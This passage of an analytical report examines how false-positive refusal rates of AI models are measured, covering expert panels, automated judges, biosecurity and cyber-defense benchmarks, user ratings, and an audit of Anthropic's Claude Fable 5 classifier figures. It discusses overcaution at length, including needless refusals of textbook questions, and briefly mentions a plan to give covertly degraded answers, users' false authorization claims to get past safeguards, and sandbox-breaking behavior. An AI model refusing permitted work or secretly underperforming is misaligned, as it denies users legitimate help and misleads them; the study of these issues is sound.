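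If experts label about 100 items in both formats, the evaluator can estimate how they choose when they accept both options, then apply that estimate to the rest of the forced votes. This assumes that experts choose in much the same way throughout the test set. Guerdan and colleagues concede that a similar assumption in their model may fail in practice.

### The policy cutoff

To turn response sets into decisions, Guerdan and colleagues use a cutoff, τ (tau), the share of people who must include an option before it counts. A website might remove a comment if at least 50% of raters include "toxic", or at least 20% if it wants to be cautious. Like the refusal threshold, τ is a policy choice that the ratings can't determine.

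For refusals, it makes sense to apply the cutoff to both responses. A refusal is a false positive if fewer than τ of the experts would accept it, and an answer is a false negative if fewer than τ would accept it. Suppose three of ten experts insist on refusing, three insist on answering, and four accept either. Each response is then acceptable to 70%. At τ = 50%, neither response counts as an error, while at τ = 80% both do. With a cutoff of 50% or below, at least one response always counts as correct, because every expert accepts at least one of the two and so at least half must accept the same one.

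Response sets can also narrow the range of error rates. Suppose all five experts accept either response on 70 of the 100 contested prompts. On the other 30, of which the model refused 18, each expert insists on one response. The 70 prompts can't produce errors under any expert's standard, so they get their own row. Across every possible labeling of the other 30, the false-positive rate runs from 14.2% to 22%, compared with 12.5% to 34.6% before. The false-negative rate runs from 9.2% to 15.1%.

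Some experts may mark both responses as reasonable to avoid a hard decision. Guerdan and colleagues argue in their code repository that forcing a choice only hides the experts' uncertainty. That is fair, but an expert who accepts every response provides no information. Evaluators can identify such experts by including some prompts with an obvious answer.

### Choosing an automated judge

Guerdan and colleagues' main experiment shows how forced choice can affect which automated judge evaluators select. Evaluators usually select the judge whose ratings best match human ones. The researchers tested this procedure with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They had each model rate every item several times in both formats.

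They then tested the chosen judges on filtering, where the judge should block the same outputs that people would block at a given cutoff, and on estimating how common a property such as toxicity is among outputs. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced votes performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. An earlier version of the paper reported 34%, based on five judges and one set of toxicity ratings. In one example from the repository, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth by the usual method.

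This happens because judges choose differently when both answers are acceptable. On one task, rating whether summaries were fluent, the researchers estimated that judges that chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the judge. If human raters tend to make the opposite choice in such cases, a judge that accepts the same answers as they do will seem to disagree with them, and a judge that accepts different answers may match their votes by chance. On the fluency task, the judge that ranked first on one forced-choice measure misjudged the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the best judge did.

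The human side of the experiment was partly simulated because the existing datasets contained only forced votes. The researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second option, and they tried a range of rates based on how the language models behaved. The gap between the two methods was usually larger at higher rates, and nobody knows which rate is realistic. None of the tasks was about refusals, so the 31% is best read as a sign that the problem can be serious. It could easily affect a panel of cautious experts who pick "refuse" whenever they are torn.

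They advise removing the ambiguity where possible, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option, and collecting response sets where that isn't possible. If only forced votes are available, comparing the full distribution of votes usually works better than comparing majority labels.

### Making decisions with a range

One objection to reporting ranges is that they don't help people make decisions. A company choosing between two models wants to know which is better, and an error rate of "between 15% and 30%" doesn't seem to help.

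But a company can often rank two models without knowing either one's exact error rate. The model in the example is Model A below. Model B makes the same decisions as Model A on the contested prompts but does better on the clear ones, refusing only 20 that it should answer and answering only 10 that it should refuse. Model C matches Model A on the clear prompts but refuses only 20 of the contested ones, including 10 of the 40 that the fifth expert would refuse. Each cell of the table gives the false-positive rate and then the false-negative rate.

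| Standard | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict experts | 15%, 20% | 10%, 16.7% | 15%, 33.3% |
| Fifth expert | 23.1%, 12.5% | 19.2%, 8.3% | 15.4%, 20.8% |
| Lenient experts | 30%, 10% | 26.7%, 5% | 16.7%, 10% |

B is better than A on both measures whichever expert is right. Their ranges of false-positive rates overlap (10% to 26.7% for B and 15% to 30% for A), but the overlap comes from judging B by a lenient standard and A by a strict one. A fair comparison uses the same standard for both. Since the two models treat the contested prompts identically, B would be better under every possible labeling of them.

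The choice between models A and C depends on the standard. The strict experts should prefer A, and the lenient ones C. The fifth expert would have to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Declaring either model the winner would mean choosing a standard for the report's readers.

Rankings sometimes stay the same when the standard changes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) compared training methods meant to reduce over-refusal and reported separate safety scores from two automated judges. The scores differed, but the order of the methods was the same. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra stayed ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at every threshold in CyberDualEval. The paper used only two judges, though, and a third might have ranked the methods differently.

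Some decisions concern only one model, such as whether its false-positive rate is low enough for release. An evaluator could then use the rule in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which estimates how well software could ever predict people's emotion labels. The paper states a result as a fact only if it holds at the least favorable end of the range, and otherwise gives just the range. By that rule, an evaluator could say that model A wrongly refuses less than half of the requests it should answer, but not less than a quarter, because the lenient experts put the figure at 30%.

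Under the same rule, a claim must also hold after allowing for sampling error. With 30 refusals out of 200 clear prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 15% runs from about 10% to 20%. Testing 2,000 such prompts would narrow the interval to roughly 13% to 17%. The larger sample would not change the gap between the strict and lenient experts, which depends on how they would label the contested prompts.

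## Using rules, sources, users or outcomes in place of expert opinion

Expert panels are slow and expensive, and their members may disagree even when they have the same facts. Evaluators therefore often take labels from other sources, such as an official list of dangerous organisms or the known identity of the people asking. These sources give definite labels without anyone judging each request, but using them changes what counts as an error.

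| Substitute | What fixes the label | What a false positive means |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule | Whether the request meets the rule's conditions | The model refused something the rule allows |
| The request's source | Who sent it, or where similar work has appeared | The model refused a legitimate person, or work like that in published research |
| Users | How they rate the response | The model refused, and users think it shouldn't have |
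| Outcomes | What happens after an answer | The model refused, but an answer would have done no harm |

### Official lists of dangerous organisms

Weidener and colleagues used fixed rules to label the 141 protein-design prompts in their RefusalBench. The prompts come in 47 sets of three. All three prompts in a set request the same kind of work, such as designing a molecule that binds tightly to a particular protein, but the protein comes from a different risk tier each time:

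- Benign: a human protein with no biosecurity flags.
- Borderline: a protein from an organism that requires a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory (the second-highest level of containment), or from one that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- Dual-use: a protein from an organism that requires a Level 4 laboratory or is on the US government's list of "select agents", or a protein that a standard database marks as a toxin.

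Anyone can check these labels by looking up the protein. If a model answers the first prompt in a set and refuses the third, the protein almost certainly caused the refusal.

The table shows six of the 19 models. The first J is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. The second J is calculated the same way, but with 15 plainly harmful prompts in place of the dual-use ones.

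| Model | All prompts | Benign | Dual-use | J, dual-use prompts | J, plainly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
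| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 refuses nearly everything, so it ranks first by refusal rate but only 13th by the first J. Claude Opus 4.7 refuses benign prompts more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.5. Because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, the change could only make the score worse.

A request isn't dangerous just because it involves a listed organism, though. Governments wrote these lists to control who may possess certain organisms and what precautions laboratories must take, not to decide which questions an AI should answer. One of the dual-use prompts requests a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step toward an antidote, but answering it still counts as a failure in the J score.

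The rules also don't take the task into account. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing an enzyme. Many of those refusals look excessive, since the proteins were ordinary human ones. But if some tasks are riskier than others, a model that adjusted for this would get no credit.

The 15 plainly harmful prompts had to meet stricter conditions: an explicitly harmful aim, a request for usable instructions, and no mention of a defensive or medical purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from eighth to second place when these prompts replace the dual-use ones. It apparently refuses obviously dangerous requests but doesn't refuse just because a prompt involves a listed organism. Biologists would disagree about whether that is good judgment or too lax.

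The false-positive rates on benign prompts are the most convincing results, because few experts would want a model to refuse those prompts. The results for the other two tiers are more doubtful. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that independent experts would have to judge whether refusals of borderline prompts were warranted.

### Is breaking a rule always a reason to refuse?

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, argue that it depends on whether the rule deserves obedience. They used a language model to write 1,290 messages in which a user wants help getting around a rule made by, for example, a government, an employer or a landlord. In the control cases the rule is fair. In the others, one of four things is wrong:

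- The authority had no right to impose the rule.
- The rule itself is indefensible or absurd.
- The authority is applying a reasonable rule unfairly, for instance retroactively.
- The rule is fine, but the user has a compelling reason for an exception.

When a rule was defective or an exception was justified, the 18 model configurations gave usable help in 24.6% of cases and refused or offered only sympathy and general information in the other 75.4%. They gave usable help in 4.2% of the control cases. Over half of the non-control cases also called for information that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past a security system, but the models declined 59.6% of the time even with those cases excluded. Grok 4 helped most often, at 58.0%, but it also helped in 33.5% of the control cases, so it was more permissive without being much better at recognizing bad rules.

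An evaluator who labeled every attempt to break a rule as "should refuse" would count all 14,650 of those refusals as correct. Pattison and colleagues count them as failures, except where the answer would have been dangerous for another reason. The labels differ even though everyone agrees on what the user requested and what the rule forbids.

The alternative labels also rest on a judgment. A language model screened the cases and rejected any in which a politically moderate observer wouldn't immediately agree that the rule was unjust. Two human reviewers then approved 98% of a sample of 200. This screening makes the labels fairly reliable but excludes contested rules, as the researchers acknowledge. The labels also depend on the user's story being true. A real tenant may leave out the landlord's side of a dispute, which gives a model some reason for caution. The 75.4% therefore applies to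 honest users facing obvious injustices.

A provider's own policy can contain bad rules too.

### Tasks from published research

Instead of applying a rule, evaluators can choose requests whose origin suggests they are legitimate. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes 61 "Routine" tasks adapted from published life-science studies. It also includes 46 invented "Red-Team" tasks that resemble ordinary research but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. In one, the user wants to produce a protein, and only its sequence reveals that it is toxic.

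The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the published research more often than the concealed hazards. If Routine tasks count as should-answer and Red-Team tasks as should-refuse, most combinations have a negative J, which is worse than refusing at random.

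That is partly because of how the researchers built the test. The Routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the Red-Team tasks avoid them. Most refusals came from providers' filters, which seem to react mainly to wording. For GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of Routine tasks and the model itself refused another 4%. Refusal rates on the two sets had a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 combinations, which suggests that much the same filters caused the refusals in both sets.

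The researchers also had agents judge whether each task should be accepted, without carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks this way, compared with 13% when they received the tasks as ordinary requests. The gain is small, and it is uncertain because filters blocked many runs before the agents could decide.

Wintermute and colleagues write that the Routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and that a model that refuses them is stricter than scientific journals. They don't call these refusals errors. They also say that no benchmark can prescribe a single correct refusal profile, because the acceptable level of risk depends on people's values and on who has access to the model. On this view, a 74% refusal rate measures how strict a system is, and each developer has to decide whether that is too strict.

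This caution seems right, because a journal's reviewers assess finished work by named scientists, who usually have institutional oversight, and don't decide whether an anonymous person should get help repeating it. The benchmark also still depends on experts. A team of 14 chose the studies, adapted the tasks and invented the hazards, so their judgment went into writing the test instead of labeling it.

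In one Routine task, the user wants to design small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles published work on antivenom. The rules of Weidener and colleagues would almost certainly classify the same request as dual-use, because the target is a toxin. A model that refused it would gain credit on their benchmark but look overly strict on the one that labels it Routine.

### Requests from known defenders

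The study of the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition based its labels on who was asking. All the students were defenders, so the researchers could treat every refusal as a false positive without assessing each prompt.

Campbell's blog post describes the responses behind the 12.2% refusal rate as outright refusals, but the full paper, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), also counts deflections and vague answers that leave out useful details. The researchers found all of these by searching for stock phrases. To check the search, three of them read 200 responses and judged 35% to be refusals, whereas the search had flagged 50%. They conclude that their published rates are upper bounds.

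That conclusion is doubtful. The 200 responses can't have been typical, since the search flagged half of them but only 12.2% of the full set. The paper's agreement figures imply that 35 of the 100 flagged responses weren't refusals, and that the search missed five refusals among the other 100. If the same proportions held across the full set, the two kinds of mistake would almost cancel out and the true rate would be about 12.3%. Five missed refusals are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show the published rate could be too low.

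The rate also varied by model, from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

The evaluators knew the students were legitimate, but the models couldn't verify this, so the 12.2% reflects the whole service and not just the models' judgment. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, supposedly to train a team. The model refused, and a security expert who saw only the prompt might have agreed with the refusal.

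The models' reaction to claims of authorization is harder to defend. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students indicated that they were authorized or taking part in a competition, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate for those prompts fell to 13.7%. Only about 6% of prompts contained such statements, so this was a drop from roughly 30 refusals to 20. A model could reasonably ignore a claim it can't check, but refusing more often because of the claim makes sense only if malicious users make it more often than honest ones do. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this pattern from people who used false claims to get around safeguards.

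Since every request was legitimate, the data also can't show whether a model that refused less would help real attackers just as readily.

Evaluators could learn more from such data by asking security experts to label a sample of the refused prompts without telling them where the prompts came from. If the experts would also have refused a third of them, better model judgment probably wouldn't prevent that third of the refusals, but verifying users might.

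### Users' ratings

Users know better than anyone whether a response satisfied them, so an evaluator could use their ratings as labels. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied such ratings, collecting 3,840 sets from 480 people in the United States. Each participant chose topics, imagined having a harmless or malicious motive for a question, and rated a response that the researchers had prepared. For example, a participant asking how vaccines work might imagine being a medical student with an assignment or a person writing a speech full of false claims about vaccines.

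The type of response explained 21.9% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it. The user's motive explained 0.04%. The study's regression results imply these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Response | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Vague or partial answer | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Refusal that offers something else | 4.1 | 4.4 |
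| Blunt refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 |

The user's motive mattered more than the 0.04% figure suggests, because its effects nearly canceled out in the overall average. When the user was malicious, people rated a blunt refusal a full point higher but rated answers slightly lower. They still considered a full answer to a malicious user more appropriate than any of the three kinds of refusal.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's behavior shapes what people believe models should do. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because participants were rating the response itself, so their ratings would naturally depend on it. Participants also answered a separate question about how far the chatbot should have complied. That question is closer to a should-refuse label, but the 21.9% doesn't come from it.

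The questions were also deliberately mild. Refusing to explain how vaccines work protects almost nobody, since a dishonest speechwriter can read about them elsewhere. Participants might have been much stricter about a request for help making a poison. The participants were only pretending to be malicious, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in role.

User satisfaction can be a poor guide even when a question has a factual answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people evaluate correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. The refusals stated that the system was unable to answer, not that answering would be unsafe. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones. If satisfaction were the reference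 standard, a model could improve its score by inventing an answer whenever it didn't know one.

A further problem with user ratings of safety refusals is that the people a harmful answer could hurt, for example through poisoning or hacking, are usually not the ones rating it. User ratings are therefore better suited to measuring the harm needless refusals do to users. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, users with a harmless motive rated a blunt refusal about three points below a full answer, but a partial answer only about 0.7 points below. A developer could use this to decide how a model should word its refusals, whatever standard determines when it refuses.

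### Measured harm

If an expert estimates that 1% of the people asking a question will misuse the answer, the most direct check is to answer many of them and count how many misuse it. The label would then depend on events instead of anyone's opinion. CyberDualEval ran a small, controlled version of this check with AI agents.

In ordinary use, however, nobody sees what would have happened if the AI had answered a request it refused. Researchers call this the "selective labels" problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a court keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have fled or committed another crime. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) makes the general point that people can observe such outcomes under only one of the possible decisions. Neither a correct refusal nor a needless one leads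 to visible harm from an answer, so harm records alone can't identify the needless ones (false positives).

Doctors face a version of the same problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines predictions of recovery for 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. Nobody could know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because doctors had limited or withdrawn life support or another complication had intervened. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery if treatment had continued.

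Shen and colleagues score prediction models separately on patients with known outcomes and on patients with only expert estimates, rather than treating these estimates as the truth. Models that ranked the first group about equally well could give quite different predictions for the second. An evaluator of refusals could keep the same separation, using outcomes where the model answered and expert estimates where it refused. But the evaluator would then still rely on expert opinion for the refused requests, which are the only ones where a false positive is possible.

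Shen and colleagues also mention a method from research on selective labels that uses differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would detain, so researchers can use the lenient judge's cases to learn what happens when such defendants are released. Some AI models likewise answer requests that others refuse, and researchers could try to track what happens after those answers. The comparison would be imperfect because people with bad intentions may seek out the lenient models.

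Even when a model answers, serious harm is rare and hard to trace. If researchers followed 10,000 answers and found no misuse, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. That would be reassuring if the refusal threshold were a 1% chance of misuse, but with a threshold of one in a million they would need roughly three million answers without any misuse.

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by running experiments on a step that comes before any harm. Two studies from February 2026 tested whether AI helps beginners with biology, with different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on written questions and computer tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a physical laboratory,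 where access to AI did not improve completion of the main sequence of tasks, although it seemed to help beginners get further through the procedures. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

An expert who had read only the first study would probably estimate a higher risk than one who had read only the second. The laboratory trial is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but it is far from conclusive. Few people in either group finished the main sequence, so the trial could have missed a real benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared.

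Neither study measured harm, and even a direct measurement of harm would leave the refusal threshold open.

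## Auditing a published false-positive rate: Claude Fable 5

Companies that build models also publish figures on how often their safeguards block requests, and they usually choose both the requests and the standard. Six questions help a reader work out what such a figure means:

1. What counted as a refusal? Partial answers and handovers to another model could go either way.
2. Who labeled the requests, and did the developer pay them?
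3. Which standard did they apply: the risk of an answer, the provider's policy, or a judgment of what the model should have done?
4. What is the denominator? It could be all sessions, all requests, or only the requests that deserved an answer.
5. What happened to contested requests?
6. What is the false-negative rate? A filter that never blocks anything has no false positives.

Claude Fable 5 is a useful case because the published figures for it run from under 5% to nearly 100%.

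### How the classifiers handle a request

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved users. Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable, which Anthropic calls a "fallback". According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, developers who connected to Fable directly got a refusal unless they had chosen to have Opus 4.8 retry flagged requests.

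Whether a fallback counts as a refusal can greatly change the results. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable ranked second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. A user of Anthropic's apps would still have received good answers to most of those. It therefore makes sense to report fallbacks separately from outright refusals.

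It is unclear what other figures count. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable refused about 35% of them. Its pass rate was 22.8% on tasks it completed alone, 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus, and 22.0% overall. Those three rates fit about 15% of tasks being diverted, so the 35% probably rests on a different definition or a different set of tasks.

A count of fallbacks also leaves out cases where Fable itself declines. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic first planned to give subtly worse answers, without telling the user, to prompts that seemed aimed at building rival language models. The count would have missed those answers too. After an outcry, the company switched to a visible handover to Opus 4.8.

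### Under 5%, about 8% and nearly 100%

| Who reported it | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback, in early data from users |
| Artificial Analysis | About 8% | Tasks that fell back, in an index made up of ten tests |
| Vals AI | Nearly 100% | Refused questions about biology and cybersecurity |

All three can be true because they have different denominators. Suppose the classifiers flag 97% of requests about biology and cybersecurity and 0.5% of everything else. If 4% of requests concern those two subjects, the overall rate is 0.04 × 0.97 + 0.96 × 0.005, or 4.4%. If 8% do, it is 8.2%. In a test consisting only of such requests, it is 97%. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found that most of the fallbacks in its index came from science questions, which fits this explanation.

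Because the rate is a share of sessions, a session with one flagged request counts the same as a session with 20. If every session had 20 requests and each affected session had only one flag, a 5% session rate would mean that 0.25% of requests were flagged. The average also hides differences between users. Someone who uses Fable to plan holidays might never see a fallback, while a biology student might see one in nearly every session.

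### From a trigger rate to a false-positive rate

All three figures are trigger rates, meaning the share of sessions, tasks or questions that set off a classifier. Calculating a false-positive rate also requires someone to judge which of them deserved an answer.

Suppose 45 of 1,000 sessions involve a fallback, and 10 of the 1,000 users mean harm. If the classifiers caught all ten, the other 35 fallbacks were mistakes and the false-positive rate is 35/990, or 3.5%. If they caught none, all 45 were mistakes and the rate is 45/990, or 4.5%. Because misuse is rare, the trigger rate is a rough upper bound on the false-positive rate per session. But the same trigger rate could come from classifiers that caught every malicious user or from ones that missed them all.

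The ceiling applies only to the average over all sessions. The Vals AI result is more informative about biology. Its questions were presumably mostly harmless, since they test knowledge. The false-positive rate on that test was therefore probably also close to 100% by a risk standard.

Anthropic has the data for a better estimate. At launch, it required customers to let it store Fable prompts and outputs for 30 days, partly to help it find and reduce false positives. Experts could label a random sample of flagged and unflagged biology requests without knowing which were which. Unflagged traffic would contain very few harmful requests, so the experts would also need a separate set of requests that should clearly be blocked. Outsiders are less able to do this, and the retention rule discouraged some of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its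 verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

Anthropic has used "false positive" in at least two ways. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version released in September, describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which makes the company's own policy the reference standard. Its August post, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), includes very low-risk requests that fall inside a deliberate "safety margin". Anthropic chose to block the requests in this margin even though they are very likely benign, so the second meaning depends on risk.

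Suppose a pupil asked Fable in June how cells copy their DNA, and the app handed the question to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so the handover was correct by the first meaning of "false positive". It was a false positive by the second, because the answer is in school textbooks. The August post uses both meanings. It describes false positives as blocks of "out-of-scope" content, but also applies the term to blocks that the broad launch policy was bound to cause.

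A hypothetical set of 1,000 biology requests shows how much the choice can matter. Of these, 10 are clearly harmful, 190 are dual-use research, 300 fall in the safety margin and 500 are clearly benign. A classifier blocks everything in the first three groups and, by accident, 25 of the clearly benign requests.

| Standard | Should answer | Wrongly blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
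| The provider's intention | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| Low risk | 800 | 325 | 41% |
| A biologist who would also answer the dual-use requests | 990 | 515 | 52% |

Judging false positives by what the provider intended to block makes sense for the engineers who train the classifier, because they need to know whether it follows the rules. But the resulting rate is a poor guide to how often users will be blocked needlessly, because a provider that intended to block everything would have a false-positive rate of zero.

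The system card shows how the two meanings of "false positive" can differ in practice. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking, and warned that this would block some benign uses. It also reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Both statements can be true if blocks inside the margin don't count as false positives, but a security worker whose harmless request is blocked there would probably count it as one.

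The third row of the table contains most of the contested requests. Anthropic treats requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use and sends them to another model, so blocking them is correct under its policy. Similar requests have different labels in different biology benchmarks, and many working biologists would presumably want them answered.

### The August revision

Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier on August 7. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described benign uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the changes, then wrote new training data based on the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology became much less likely to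 trigger a fallback. Flagged biology requests now went to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

Unlike the panels that label test sets, the experts here commented on rules, which then determined the labels for a very large number of requests. One overcautious sentence in the constitution could therefore cause more needless blocks than any single mislabeled prompt. Anthropic describes the experts as diverse but doesn't say how many there were, what their professions were or what they disagreed about. If the same experts later labeled an audit sample, their labels would be a weak check on the classifier because they helped shape its rules.

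If the traffic was otherwise similar, the 85% drop means that the new classifier eliminated at least 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks that the original classifier triggered at launch. Each of those requests was either allowed under the new rules or forbidden but missed by the new classifier. If nearly all were allowed, most of the biology fallbacks at launch were unnecessary by the standard that Anthropic adopted two months later.

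Only a false-negative rate could confirm this, and the post doesn't include one. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean that the classifier misses 10 in 1,000 harmful requests or 100 in 1,000.

The company disclosed somewhat more about cybersecurity in June. An outside partner sent Fable harmful single-message requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defenses, and Fable complied with none. The launch post doesn't include the number of requests. If there were 30, the true rate of harmful answers could plausibly be as high as 10%, and if there were 300, about 1%.

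### Anthropic's reasons and the complaints

Anthropic gives several reasons for the strict launch policy. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial work can also look alike, which lets people with bad intentions present dangerous work as ordinary research. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The company judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

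The first three reasons support a low refusal threshold for advanced research. They are much weaker reasons for blocking a question from a school textbook, since the answer gives an attacker almost nothing. The case for those blocks depends on the last reason, that the classifier wasn't yet precise enough and other users would have had to wait longer for the model. Biology users bore most of the burden of that choice.

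Falling back to Opus has both a smaller downside and a smaller benefit than refusing, because the user still gets an answer. When a fallback is needless, the user loses only what Fable's answer would have added to Opus's. That difference is probably close to zero for "What is protein?", which triggered a fallback in launch week, but it could be large for drug design. When a fallback is justified, it likewise prevents only the harm that Fable's extra help would have enabled.

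Users still complained about overblocking. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had become a running joke, and that some people's sessions stopped mid-task after a benign request. Understanding AI judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. The Batch objected that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable's capabilities directly. Testing without the classifiers measures a model that the public can't use, and scores obtained with them can change whenever Anthropic retunes them.

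Nearly everyone would agree that a model should answer "What is protein?", so blocking it is a false positive by any ordinary standard of risk. Anecdotes like this can't show how often silly blocks happen, though. The published rates cover far more requests, but they don't separate out the blocks that were equally silly.

### Fewer blocks or fewer mistakes

Later announcements have blurred this distinction. The summary of Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Further down, it describes the same figure as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a change in policy, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. If 60 of every 100 earlier interventions had blocked such searches, as the old rules required, allowing the searches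 would have cut interventions by 60% even if the classifier made as many mistakes as before.

The description of the 85% reduction for biology changed in a similar way. In August it covered all biology fallbacks, but in September Anthropic applied the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two reductions can differ. Suppose 10 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were dual-use requests that the classifier still blocks. If total fallbacks dropped from 100 to 15, the other fallbacks fell from 90 to 5, or by 94%.

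Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects account for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's must have concerned cybersecurity. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes the same 55% as a reduction in "unnecessary" blocks, which is a claim about errors rather than about how often blocks occur.

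Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the drop in blocks is probably good for users. If the August and November reductions are comparable, biology blocks have fallen to about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6). A virologist might hardly notice the change, because Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and sends them to Opus 5. Researchers who need more access can apply to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* verification program for the life sciences, which adjusts the safeguards for approved users.
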